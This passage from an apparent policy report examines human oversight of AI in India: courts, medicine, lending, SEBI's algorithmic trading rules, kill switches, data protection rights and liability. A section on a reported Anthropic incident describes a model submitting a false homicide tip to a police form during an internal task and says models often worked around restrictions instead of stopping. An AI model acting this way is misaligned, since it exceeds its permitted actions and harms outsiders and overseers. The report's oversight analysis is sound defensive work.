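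The Supreme Court's research centre published a white paper on AI and the judiciary in November 2025. It discussed invented citations and bias, and made non-binding recommendations that courts verify AI output, set up ethics committees and prefer secure in-house systems. The Supreme Court's judgment of July 2026 has more authority, but its call for a human in the loop at every stage of adjudication adds little by itself, because every court already has a judge. Kerala's requirement to record what somebody checked, and how, is more useful.

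### Doctors

The clearest Indian rule on AI in medicine is in the Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020, which form part of the code of conduct for doctors. AI may help a doctor evaluate a patient or choose a treatment, but it may not counsel patients or prescribe medicine. Only a registered doctor may do these things, and the doctor must communicate with the patient directly. A doctor who breaches the code can face proceedings before a medical council. The rule covers remote consultations, so it doesn't directly govern a radiologist who uses AI to read scans in a hospital.

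The Indian Council of Medical Research, the government's medical research body, addressed AI more generally in its 2023 ethical guidelines. It recommended a human in the loop to oversee how a system performs, and said that people and institutions must be accountable. The guidelines are mainly useful to the ethics committees that approve medical research. They don't specify how a busy clinic should arrange human oversight.

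The drug regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, regulates medical software as a product. Software that diagnoses or treats disease is a medical device under Indian law, and the Medical Devices Rules, 2017 divide devices into four classes by risk. In October 2025 the regulator published draft guidance on how these rules apply to software, including AI. Licensing can keep a badly tested tool off the market, but it cannot determine how a hospital uses the tool or how many scans the hospital expects each radiologist to read in a day.

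### Whom the overseer works for

Judges and doctors may use assistants, reference books and software, but they are personally responsible for their decisions and cannot delegate that responsibility. They can't defend a bad decision by saying that the software recommended it. A patient can sue the doctor, and a litigant can appeal against the judge's reasoning. A loan officer's duties, by contrast, are mostly to the bank, and no professional council will hear a complaint that the officer followed a score without thinking.

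A bank's interests differ from a loan applicant's. Suppose a bank expects to earn 8,000 rupees on a loan of 100,000. Wrongly refusing a reliable borrower costs it 8,000 rupees, while lending to someone who repays nothing costs it up to 100,000. A bank with one overseer will therefore want that person to look for bad approvals, but the applicants who most need a human check are the ones it has refused. An insurer has an even more direct conflict, since each claim it rejects saves it money.

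Professional duty reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. A doctor in a private hospital may face pressure to order profitable treatments, and a judge with a long list of cases has a reason to accept a convenient draft. The company law tribunal that relied on invented authorities had a duty to decide for itself. The Pakistani physicians misled by altered advice were qualified doctors, although they had no real patients to protect.

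A personal duty also doesn't give professionals more time. A radiologist with too many scans to read is responsible for mistakes that only the hospital could prevent, by hiring another radiologist. The RBI's approach is better in this respect because it holds the bank responsible for its models, and the bank decides how many officers it employs and how many files they get.

Indian insurers already employ someone who has both kinds of duty. Each must have an appointed actuary, a qualified professional who works for the company but has personal duties under the regulator's rules. The actuary must report certain serious breaches to IRDAI if the directors fail to correct them. A large lender could give its chief overseer a similar position, with a duty to tell the RBI when there are too many cases to check properly. The lender would still pay that person's salary, but they could point to a legal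 duty if a manager asked them to keep quiet.

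## Overseeing systems that act faster than a person can check

Requiring a person to approve each order would effectively ban most algorithmic trading. A loan officer can spend 12 minutes on a file because the applicant can wait, but a trading program can send ten orders a second. Even if a person needed only five seconds to approve an order, one such program would keep 50 people busy, and prices would often have moved before they answered. Algorithmic trading accounts for about 70% of turnover in US shares, according to an International Monetary Fund report cited by Malik (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Governance*.

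Bank fraud filters leave just as little time, because the software has to accept or refuse a card payment while the customer stands at the till. Staff can review refused payments afterwards, but they cannot approve each decision in the second or two available.

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as searching websites, filling in forms and running programs. A person could check any one of these actions, but a long task may take hundreds. Someone who had to approve them all would save little time by using the agent, and would soon be clicking "accept" without checking, like the officer with 600 ration files.

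For all these systems, the person has to be on the loop, meaning the system acts first. A law can still require people to decide what the system may do, approve its most serious actions and be ready to stop it.

### What a law can require instead

A government hospital that uses an AI agent to order supplies could, for example, limit it in advance to approved suppliers, 50,000 rupees an order and 500,000 rupees a day. The payment system should enforce these limits, because the agent may not follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. The limits cap the damage but do not prevent bad decisions within them, such as spending the whole daily allowance on gloves the hospital does not need.

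The hospital can also require a person's approval for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as buying a custom-made implant that the supplier won't take back. This keeps requests few enough for someone to read them properly. The rule fails when harm builds up through many cheap orders, or when the hospital has misjudged which actions are serious. For example, sending a form costs nothing, but the recipient may act on it before anyone can withdraw it.

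An automatic pause, or circuit breaker, halts the system when its activity leaves set bounds. The hospital might set the pause to trigger if the agent places three times the usual number of orders in an hour. Nobody has to notice the problem first. But the pause should last until a person has found the cause, or the agent may repeat the fault. A pause also misses mistakes that look normal. If the agent orders children's doses of a drug instead of adult doses, in the usual quantities, its orders stay within the bounds. Tighter bounds would catch more faults but would also stop the agent during an epidemic, when the hospital needs three times as many gloves.

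Logs record what the system did, when, and on what information. They let the hospital trace the wrong doses back to their source, but only after the order has gone out. People also have to be able to follow them. A list of the 40 orders the agent placed today is more useful to a pharmacist than 10,000 lines recording every step the software took.

Finally, the hospital needs a stop control, a named person who holds it, and a safe fallback, such as staff ordering by telephone. Unlike automatic bounds, a stop control can deal with faults that nobody foresaw. But it helps only once the holder learns that something is wrong, and it cannot undo what the agent has already done.

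### SEBI's rules for retail trading algorithms

Indian securities markets already use several of these safeguards. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) set rules in February 2025 for ordinary investors who trade by algorithm through a broker's systems. The rules were due to start that August, but brokers and software vendors asked for more time. The rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026, the date SEBI (2025) set in a later circular.

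People make the main decisions before trading begins. A broker needs the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers and for any change to it. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them only if the algorithms send more than ten orders a second to an exchange. Finsec Law's *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading* explains that brokers must monitor orders in real time and reject those above this rate from unregistered algorithms.

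This limit covers only the speed of trading, not its quality. A home-made algorithm that sends nine orders a second could place just over 200,000 in a full trading day without anyone at the exchange having looked at its logic. That is defensible because the investor is mostly risking their own money and the orders still leave an audit trail, though an algorithm under the limit can still lose someone's savings.

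SEBI is stricter about "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user cannot see. The vendor must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on the algorithm, and register it again if the logic changes. The re-registration rule works well for software that a programmer updates occasionally, but it is hard to apply to a system that learns from live data, because the system's behaviour may change every day and it is unclear when it has become a new algorithm.

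If an algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can use a kill switch to stop all orders that carry the algorithm's identifier. A vendor's algorithm can have the same identifier at every broker, so the exchange can stop a faulty product for all its users while everyone else keeps trading. The rules do not cover what happens to shares the algorithm has already bought. If it is stopped after buying but before selling, the investor still owns the shares, and their price may be falling.

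SEBI uses "kill switch" in two senses. It refers to the exchange's "ability to use" the switch, which suggests a stop control that somebody decides to press. But in a footnote it describes the switch as a last line of defence that should halt trading automatically when predefined conditions are met, which is an automatic pause. The two fail in different ways, and a law that required only a "kill switch" would let each firm choose the cheaper one.

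Neither version deals well with harm that several algorithms cause together. Malik describes an April 2026 study in which the Dutch financial markets regulator warned that self-learning algorithms could produce what looks like market abuse without anyone intending it. It also warned that firms training similar models on similar data may arrive at strategies that reinforce each other. Each algorithm could stay within its own bounds while this happened. Only the exchange sees all the orders, so it must have the duty to look for such patterns.

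### The AI guidelines SEBI has not yet issued

SEBI proposed broader rules on 20 June 2025 in a consultation paper, *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets*. The rules would cover AI used by brokers, exchanges and mutual funds, including tools that give investment advice. The table compares the proposed rules with the trading rules already in force.

| Safeguard | Retail algorithm rules, in force | AI proposals of June 2025 |
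|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Brokers reject more than ten orders a second from an unregistered algorithm | Testing before use, but no numerical limits |
| Human approval | The exchange approves algorithms and changes to them, not single orders | Human review of outputs, as a possible control |
| Automatic pause | The exchange's kill switch, on predefined conditions | Circuit breakers and kill switches, as possible controls |
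| Logs | An identifier on each algorithmic order | Logs that allow someone to reconstruct events in order; input and output data kept for five years |
| Stop control and fallback | The exchange can halt one algorithm | A switch to "manual feedback"; an alternative process if the AI fails |

The proposals are strongest on fallback plans and logs. They are weaker on stopping a model, because SEBI put kill switches in an annex of measures that firms "may refer" to. SEBI also proposed that a senior manager with technical knowledge be responsible for overseeing each firm's models, but it did not propose giving anyone express authority to halt one. Malik notes that no major regulator has authorised AI agents to trade without a human sponsor, and that the Dutch regulator would want an accountable "natural or legal person" behind any such agent. A company is a legal person, so a firm could meet that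 condition without assigning anyone to monitor the agent's trades.

SEBI proposed lighter duties for AI that does not directly affect customers, such as internal compliance, market surveillance and cybersecurity tools. These duties leave out the requirements for a fallback plan, a senior manager and detailed logs. The list also refers to a paragraph 5.1(n) that does not exist in the paper, so the final version may differ. Lighter duties make sense for software that only sends alerts to staff, but a cybersecurity tool that locks accounts by itself could shut thousands of investors out during a market fall. A firm could cite SEBI's examples to argue that this tool needs no fallback.

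SEBI was still preparing the guidelines in late November 2026, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026). On 19 August its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, had said they would come "shortly" and would require "kill-switch and humans-in-the-loop controls along with data controls", in tiers, according to News Arena's *SEBI to soon issue AI/ML guidelines for capital markets* (2026). Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026) reported that he again said on 14 November that they would come soon.

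Pandey's summaries suggest that SEBI will turn the kill switch from an optional control into a requirement, at least for some firms. In November he also described the human in the loop as a way to put "critical decisions" under human oversight. SEBI could sensibly define these decisions as starting an algorithm, raising its limits, changing its logic and restarting it after a halt, since a person has time to think about all of these. They can't include individual orders from a fast algorithm, which come too quickly for a person to check.

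### A false tip that went unnoticed for two months

A stop control would have made no difference in an incident that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an internal assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case.

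The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip*, 2026), 81 days after it was sent. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, at most about 19 of the 81 days passed between discovery and notification, and most of the delay came before anyone noticed the tip.

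The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, but the spam filter belonged to someone else's website, and Anthropic had not arranged it as a safeguard.

Anthropic could presumably have halted the assignment at any moment, but no one had a reason to. An automatic pause triggered by an unusual amount of activity would probably not have helped either, because the model sent only one form. It would have worked much better to require a person to approve any form before the model sent it to a real organisation, or to limit the model to copies of websites. In another case in the report, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

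Anthropic thought that clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, according to the PyTorch Korea forum's summary of the report (2026). It added that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. In most of the cases, a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Both points are reasons for a law to require limits that the surrounding systems enforce, rather than accept written instructions to the agent as limits.

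Logs alone would not have solved the problem of detection. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) for security incidents during tests and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across that set in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 77 working years.

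A duty to keep logs should therefore come with a duty to review them, with software doing most of the reading. The deployer could keep a short separate list of actions that affect outsiders, such as messages sent, forms submitted and payments made, and have a person check it every day or week. Outsiders can't do this checking. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records but had no way to know that an AI model had written it.

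### Whether a stop control is enough

Regulators like stop controls because the same requirement fits every kind of system. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) describes the RBI's June draft as ruling out any AI model that a bank cannot shut down immediately. A stop control limits the harm from a system's mistakes only if somebody notices the fault in time, has the authority to act on it, and can stop the system without unacceptable consequences. Unless those conditions are met, the power to halt a system does not justify dropping other requirements, such as approvals and limits.

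If a fault does harm at a steady rate, the total harm before the system is stopped is roughly the rate multiplied by the delay, which includes the time people take to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the system. Suppose a bank's fraud filter starts refusing 20 genuine payments a minute. If staff take ten minutes to notice, five to decide and one to switch the filter off, it will have refused 320 payments. If the fault begins on a Saturday evening and nobody notices for 36 hours, the total exceeds 43,000. Limits reduce the rate and automatic pauses shorten the time it takes to notice, so relying on a stop control makes most sense when these other safeguards are already in place. A stop control doesn't help with a single harmful action like the false tip, which was complete before anyone could have intervened.

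Authority to stop a system matters most at night and at weekends. An employee who sees payments failing at two in the morning may have to wake three managers before stopping the filter. A law could require the deployer to name, for every hour the system runs, a person who may stop it without asking first. As with the "stop-the-line" authority in the EDPS checklist, that person should face no reprisal, even for a false alarm.

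The fraud filter also shows why stopping a system can do harm. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day and the filter normally catches 900 frauds a day, averaging 5,000 rupees each. Switching it off would let through about 4.5 million rupees of fraud a day, and more once criminals noticed. Leaving it on would refuse 28,800 genuine payments a day, including some for medicine or a train home. Halting all payments until engineers fixed the filter would be worse than either.

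The bank needs a fallback between leaving the filter running and switching it off. It could go back to last month's version, or hold only large transfers to new recipients while call-centre staff release payments that customers confirm. It has to prepare this beforehand, because nobody can design a substitute filter during a failure. It should also decide in advance how many wrongly refused payments justify the switch, so that the person on duty doesn't have to weigh fraud losses against stranded customers alone. Once the fallback is running, somebody still has to find the people whose payments the filter refused.

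Stopping was much less disruptive for Anthropic. After the October cases, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which delayed some research but cut off no customers. A stop control is almost enough for a system like that, provided the harm is reversible and somebody is watching. A hospital, a bank or a ration office can rarely stop so easily, so its fallback matters as much as its stop control.

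Regulators can test both through rehearsals. When SEBI introduced its retail trading rules, brokers that were not yet ready had to take part in at least one mock trading session by 3 January 2026. Those that missed this or the earlier deadlines could not take on new retail clients for algorithmic trading. A regulator could start a similar session with a planted fault and time how long the firm took to notice it, stop the system and get its fallback working.

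## The affected person's right to notice, reasons and human review

A stop control doesn't help when nobody inside the organisation has noticed the mistake, and the affected person often notices it first. Haryana's pension database listed Dhuli Chand as dead, which he could disprove by appearing in person. Even a careful officer with access to the original records will miss an error if those records don't contain the fact that exposes it.

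Oversight inside an organisation therefore needs to be paired with rights that let the affected person supply the missing fact and that require somebody to consider it.

### Notice, reasons, correction and review

Notice means telling a person that AI played a part in a decision about them. Without it, a pensioner whose money doesn't arrive may blame the bank. When a British parliamentary committee called for an AI law in September 2026, its chair, Alex Sobel, said people should "know when AI is being used in the decisions that affect" them (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). But a line at the bottom of a form saying the department may use automated tools won't help anyone find a mistake.

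Reasons have to be specific to the case so that the affected person can answer them. A pensioner can answer "the tax database shows that you earned 600,000 rupees last year", but not "income above the limit". A general account of how the software matches records is useful to an auditor but doesn't show the pensioner what she has to disprove.

A right to correct the facts before a decision takes effect can prevent harm. The affected person can use this right only if they are given the reasons beforehand, because they can't rebut an allegation they haven't seen.

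In a human review, a different person with the power to reverse the decision looks at the case afresh. This protects people whose evidence the first officer ignored or misunderstood, since that officer would have a motive to defend their own decision if asked to reconsider it.

Indian public authorities must already give people some of these protections. In State of Orissa v Binapani Dei (1967), a state government decided that a doctor it employed was older than she had said, and retired her. The Supreme Court held that the state should first have disclosed the evidence to her and let her respond. A pensioner whom software lists as too young could rely on the same principle, but the principle doesn't entitle her to know that software was involved.

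### What the data protection law provides

The *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Parliament of India, 2023), or DPDP Act, is the general statute closest to providing these rights. It places duties on the "data fiduciary", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The data fiduciary will usually be the deployer. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2025) set out the details.

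| Provision | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (section 8) | Data likely to be used in a decision about someone must be complete, accurate and consistent | Concerns the data, not the decision |
| Access and correction (sections 11 and 12) | A summary of one's data, and correction of errors | Mostly limited to data processed by consent |
| Grievances (section 13, rule 14) | A response within at most 90 days, then a complaint to the Data Protection Board | The same official may answer the grievance |
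| Information on state benefits (rule 5) | Notice that the state is processing one's data, with a contact person | Need not mention AI or give reasons |
| Checks on algorithms (rule 13) | Large data holders must check that their software is unlikely to endanger people's rights | The affected person never sees the result |

The accuracy duty is the most promising of these, but a department could claim to have met it even after a false match. If software confuses a poor widow with a landowner of the same name, both original records may be accurate. The better reading is that "this widow owns land" is itself personal data about her, and is inaccurate. The Rules also weaken the duty for state benefits, requiring only "reasonable efforts" at accuracy, where the Act requires an organisation to "ensure" it. Rules can't override an Act, but a department accused of an error will quote the weaker wording.

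The right to correction is weakest where welfare errors are most common. The state may process data to provide a benefit without fresh consent, including data from official databases that the central government has designated. A pensioner could correct the address on her own application, but may have no right to correct an entry that the department took from a death register. This is open to argument, because one exemption releases the state from correcting data it doesn't use for decisions, which implies that it must correct data it does use.

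The duty to check algorithms applies only to "significant" data fiduciaries, which the central government designates on grounds such as the volume and sensitivity of their data. The rule lists software for hosting, displaying, storing, updating and sharing data, among other things, but not for scoring people, matching records or making decisions, so a company could argue that its credit model isn't covered. Significant data fiduciaries must also carry out an annual impact assessment and audit, and the report on both goes to the Board.

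None of the provisions in the table is in force yet. The sections that set up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025. The rule on consent managers, companies that help people give and withdraw consent, followed a year later, as Verma (2026) describes in *DPDP Dilemma*. This rule does little to help a pensioner whose consent the state doesn't need. The remaining duties and the penalties start on 13 May 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*.

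The Data Protection Board of India has no chairperson or members. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026, but an official told Hindustan Times that it had still not finalised the appointments on 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Chaudhary (2026) writes in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts have nevertheless been referring litigants to the Board.

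Even a fully staffed Board would be slow for someone living on a pension. She must first use the department's grievance procedure, which can take 90 days. The Board then has six months to complete an inquiry, which it may extend. After nine months, a pensioner on Haryana's 2023 rate of 2,750 rupees a month would have lost about 25,000 rupees. If the Board fines the department, the money goes to the government. The Board can issue directions, which might include correcting a record, but the Act gives it no express power to restore a pension.

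### Exemptions for the state and for startups

A department that uses software to look for welfare fraud may escape most of these duties. The Act exempts data processed "in the interest of" preventing, detecting or investigating any offence or breach of law, and the exemption removes the accuracy duty and the rights to correction and grievance redress. Several neighbouring exemptions apply only where the processing is "necessary", but this one does not contain that word. Navadia (2026) criticises the Act's state exemptions for lacking a review of necessity. The lack of a necessity requirement matters here because a department could describe almost any eligibility check as a search for fraud.

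The central government can also exempt whole state agencies from the Act, on grounds such as security and public order. It can exempt selected businesses, including startups, from the accuracy and access duties, so a new lending app might owe a refused borrower less than an old bank does. For five years, it may also suspend any provision for any organisation. Pattanaik argues that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business. There is a good case for a higher standard on accuracy in welfare decisions, because a pensioner can't turn to another state the way a refused borrower can turn to another lender.

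### The missing right against automated decisions

The DPDP Act contains no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. Yadav (2026) calls it "entirely silent" on automated decisions, profiling and the explanation of machine outputs. The national AI Governance Guidelines nevertheless describe the Act as empowering the Board to investigate harms from the misuse of AI-driven profiling (quoted in Bahukhandi, 2026, *AI Regulation In India*). The Board could do so if the profiling breached one of the Act's duties, such as accuracy. But if a lender's data are accurate and its model draws an absurd conclusion from them, it is hard to say which duty the lender has broken.

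An opinion article in the Deccan Herald objects that people harmed by an automated error get no relief, because the Act defines "loss" but uses the term only in setting penalties. *Informational Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tandon and Gupta, 2025) proposes amending the Act so that critical decisions based on personal data undergo human review and are not made solely by automated processing.

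Their proposal would fill the gap, but the word "solely" would bring in a problem from European law, where a decision may fall outside the rule because a clerk clicked "confirm". A safer rule would give people a right to review of any consequential decision in which an AI output carried real weight, whether or not an official signed it. Parliament would almost certainly have to make this change, because a new right of review goes well beyond the government's power to issue orders removing difficulties in applying the Act. The government used that power in 2026 to clarify the requirements for children's and disabled people's consent and for data audits (India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*, 2026).

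### Consumer commissions and food grievance officers

The Guidelines also list consumer law among the existing laws that can govern AI. The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 lets a customer complain about a deficient service to a district commission, which can order compensation and charges no fee for small claims. This is a good remedy for a patient whose insurer wrongly rejects a claim, whether a person or a program made the mistake.

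The Consumer Protection Act mostly doesn't cover pensioners, because it excludes services provided free of charge. A refused borrower's position is less certain. Banking counts as a service, but a commission may treat the choice of borrowers as a matter for the bank, and the RBI's 2021 ombudsman scheme expressly excluded complaints about a lender's commercial judgement. Consumer law also gives no general right to learn that an algorithm was involved.

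The National Food Security Act, 2013 offers more to families who lose their rations. Each state must have a grievance officer in every district and a State Food Commission to hear appeals. An official who fails, without reasonable cause, to provide the relief recommended by the district officer can be fined up to 5,000 rupees. People who don't receive the food they are entitled to can claim a cash allowance from the state.

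This is much closer to human review than anything in the DPDP Act, because somebody local can order the remedy. Its weakness is the word "entitled", since a state could argue that a family it has struck off the list is no longer entitled to anything and so has no grievance to hear. Amending the Act to cover removal from the list expressly would close that gap. The procedure also begins only when a family complains, and it covers food but not pensions.

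### A pensioner wrongly flagged

Suppose Savitri, a widow of 71 in a village in Haryana, draws an old-age pension of 2,750 rupees a month. Software wrongly matches her with another Savitri of about the same age, who receives a railway family pension, and flags her as ineligible. An officer compares the two records and finds nothing to show that the match is wrong, because the names and birth years agree and the railway record gives no address.

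Savitri could show it in one sentence, since her husband was a farm labourer who never worked for the railways. To get that sentence out of her, the department could follow a timetable like this one:

| Day | What happens | Pension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software flags her | Continues |
| 10 | An officer has compared the source records and either drops the flag or issues a notice | Continues |
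| 15 | Someone delivers the notice and reads it to her | Continues |
| 45 | Her time to answer ends; if she has not answered, an official visits her | Continues |
| 55 | The officer decides and gives reasons | Continues |
| 85 | A different officer has reviewed any decision to stop the pension | Stops only if the reviewer agrees |

The notice should tell Savitri that records link her to a railway pension, that a computer made the link, and that the department will stop her pension if the link is correct. It should also say that payment continues for now, and where she can respond. Giving details of the railway pension raises a privacy problem, because it belongs to somebody else. The department could give the last four digits of the bank account that receives it and the name of the railway office, which is enough for Savitri to say that she has no connection to either.

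Under the DPDP Act, people may choose to read a consent notice in English or any of the 22 languages in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. A law on AI decisions could extend this choice to notices like Savitri's, but translation alone would not be enough. The list leaves out Gondi and Bhili, which millions of people speak, and a written notice doesn't help someone who can't read.

A postal worker or village official should deliver the notice by hand, read it aloud, and record the date. The 30 days should run from then. A text message is cheap, but after Haryana's automatic updates of phone numbers, it may reach a relative in another town instead of the affected person. Texts and recorded calls can serve as extra reminders.

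Silence should never count as agreement, as it did in Michigan's fraud system. If Savitri doesn't answer, the department doesn't yet know why, and will find out at the visit on day 45.

Once Savitri answers, the department should ask the railway office whether its pensioner is the same woman. The department can do this with one letter, while Savitri would struggle to prove that she doesn't receive a pension. If the railway office says that its pensioner is somebody else, the officer drops the flag. The department must also correct the link in every database that copied it and record that the two women are different people. Otherwise the same software will flag Savitri again next year.

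If the officer still decides against Savitri, the case goes to a reviewer who doesn't report to that officer and can restore everything, including back payments. The reviewer should talk to her, in person or by telephone, and form a view before reading the officer's conclusion.

### Whether payment continues

In Goldberg v Kelly (1970), the United States Supreme Court held that New York could not stop welfare payments first and hold hearings afterwards, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting. In Mathews v Eldridge (1976), it allowed disability benefits to stop before a hearing, partly because people did not have to be poor to receive them. Financial need is a sensible dividing line for India too. A subsistence pension or a ration card should continue until the review is over, but a subsidy for a well-off farmer's second pump could stop sooner.

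On this timetable, an ineligible pensioner would collect about three extra payments, or 8,250 rupees. Some people would contest a correct decision just to get them. A deadline for the reviewer limits the loss better than stopping payment does, because it binds the department, which controls how long the review takes. The department should recover the money only from people who deceived it. If every unsuccessful claimant had to repay, Savitri might give up a good case for fear of a debt.

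LiveLaw's article on human decision-making recounts the death of Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old girl in Jharkhand, in September 2017. It says she starved after her family's ration card was cancelled. State officials blamed malaria. Whatever the cause of her death, no later review could have restored the meals the family missed.

Continued payment does not help a new applicant, who has no payment to continue. The Hyderabad widow waited more than four years for an answer to her application. For cases like hers, the law could set a deadline after which the applicant receives the benefit provisionally until somebody decides the application.

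### People who never complain

Rights of this kind tend to favour people who can read a notice, travel to an office and keep going back. Savitri may be unable to do any of these. About a quarter of Indians over the age of six could not read and write at the 2011 census, and the share was higher among the old. Existing procedures make this worse. The Data Protection Board will work mainly online, which spares people a journey to Delhi but excludes those without a connection, and appeals from it require a digital payment. The DPDP Act also allows a penalty of up to 10,000 rupees for a "false or frivolous" complaint. That is more than three months of Savitri's pension, and it could deter nervous complainants who don't know that the Board may impose it only for a significant breach.

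A right to request review can leave most wrong decisions in place, because many people may not use it. Suppose software wrongly flags 2,000 pensioners, and the department confirms all the flags and stops their pensions. If 30% of them ask for review and the reviewers make no mistakes, 600 people get their pensions back and the other 1,400 don't.

If a second officer automatically reviews every adverse decision and catches 60% of the errors among the 1,400 people who didn't ask for a review, another 840 people keep their pensions and 560 still wrongly lose them. But 60% is optimistic if the officer only rereads the file, because nothing in Savitri's file reveals the error. The review therefore has to include a conversation with the pensioner to find the missing fact. Automatic review of this kind is expensive, which is another reason to limit it to decisions that take away something essential.

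Local service centres, where an operator with a computer files applications for villagers, could take spoken complaints. The operator would type up what Savitri says, read it back and give her a numbered receipt. The department should pay for this, since a fee of even 50 rupees would put some people off. The operator may have typed the wrong data in the first place, or may want a bribe, so people also need another way to complain, such as the village council office or a free telephone line that a person answers.

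The burden of proof should also lie with the deployer. Under the DPDP Act, when consent is disputed, the organisation must already prove that it gave notice and that the person consented. A department that stops a pension should likewise have to prove its case with evidence other than the software's output. For Daya Kor's family in Haryana, the department would then have had to show where a nine-year-old's supposed income came from, instead of leaving Kor's son to disprove it. The rule would also help people who never speak up, if the reviewer has to apply it in every case.

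## Who answers when oversight fails, and how anyone would know

If a department stops Savitri's pension because of a false match, a review can restore the payments, but someone should also answer for the months she went without. The officer who confirmed the match may have had 48 seconds for the file and no access to the records that would have exposed the error, yet is the obvious person to hold responsible because their name is on the order.

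### When the overseer takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares an overseer in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who protects a system's reputation by taking the blame for it, despite having barely controlled it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had tolerated a clogged pipe for weeks.

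After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, thinks the safety driver's distraction was a predictable result of asking someone to watch a system that nearly always works. People also blame social workers for ignoring the data when they override predictive software and a tragedy follows, and for discrimination when they follow the software and it discriminates.

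Blaming the individual is sometimes fair. The Gujarat tax officer who cited a non-existent judgment could have looked it up in a few minutes.

Overseers without a choice may also stop feeling responsible. In the experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 people chose how to rescue a drone in trouble, and an AI system limited each of them to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Those with one option made the best decisions, because the system always left the right action available. But they felt less responsible when the drone crashed, and they didn't hold the developer any more responsible. The participants were not trained overseers and nothing real was at stake. Still, an officer whose screen has only a "confirm" button could easily feel no responsibility for a decision the department holds them responsible for.

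### Overseer, deployer or provider

Indian law has no special rule for failures of AI oversight. Menezes (2026), in *Human Responsibility in the Age of Algorithms*, explains that someone suing for negligence must prove a duty of care, a breach, a causal link and damage. Menezes adds that Indian courts have not yet ruled definitively on liability for AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviews its actions. The book treats the approvals of a reviewer who handles 300 cases a day as evidence that the organisation designed its oversight badly.

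Making overseers personally liable encourages them to protect themselves. Officers who expect trouble only for wrongly continuing a pension will confirm every flag, or reject every flag if they expect trouble only for wrongly stopping one, so in either case they have no reason to read the file. Officers also can't afford to compensate hundreds of pensioners. Personal liability is appropriate for an officer who took a bribe, falsified a record or didn't check the case despite having the time and documents to do so.

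The deployer sets the caseload, hires the staff and decides whether to reward them for agreeing with the machine. Making the deployer pay for mistakes gives it a reason to do these things well, and it usually has the money. But it then also has a reason to hide mistakes, so liability works badly without records that outsiders can inspect.

Providers often avoid liability by contract, even for software faults that only they can fix. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) observes that putting a human in the loop can shift liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for downstream harm. But if only the provider were liable, a department would have less reason to employ enough officers.

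Shared liability gives both the deployer and the provider a reason to be careful, but they may spend years blaming each other. The affected person shouldn't have to wait for that dispute to end. She could recover full compensation from the deployer, which would then claim the provider's share under their contract. If the deployer is small and has no influence over the provider, the provider should instead be liable to her directly.

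### What negligence law would ask

Htin analyses oversight with a formula that American courts sometimes use. A party is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose an officer costs a department 4,000 rupees a day and checks 40 flagged files, so each check costs 100 rupees. One flag in five is wrong, and the officer catches 60% of the wrong ones. A check then has a 12% chance of preventing a wrongful stoppage. If each stoppage costs a pensioner 25,000 rupees, the check prevents an average loss of 3,000 rupees. That is 30 times the cost of the check, so skipping it would clearly be negligent.

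The formula gives less guidance when nobody can say what adequate checking would cost. Htin's example is software that finds tumours from patterns doctors can't see. Checking its output may be impossible, in which case *B* is effectively infinite and nobody is negligent under the formula. The formula also treats a loss of 25,000 rupees the same whether a pensioner or a banker bears it.

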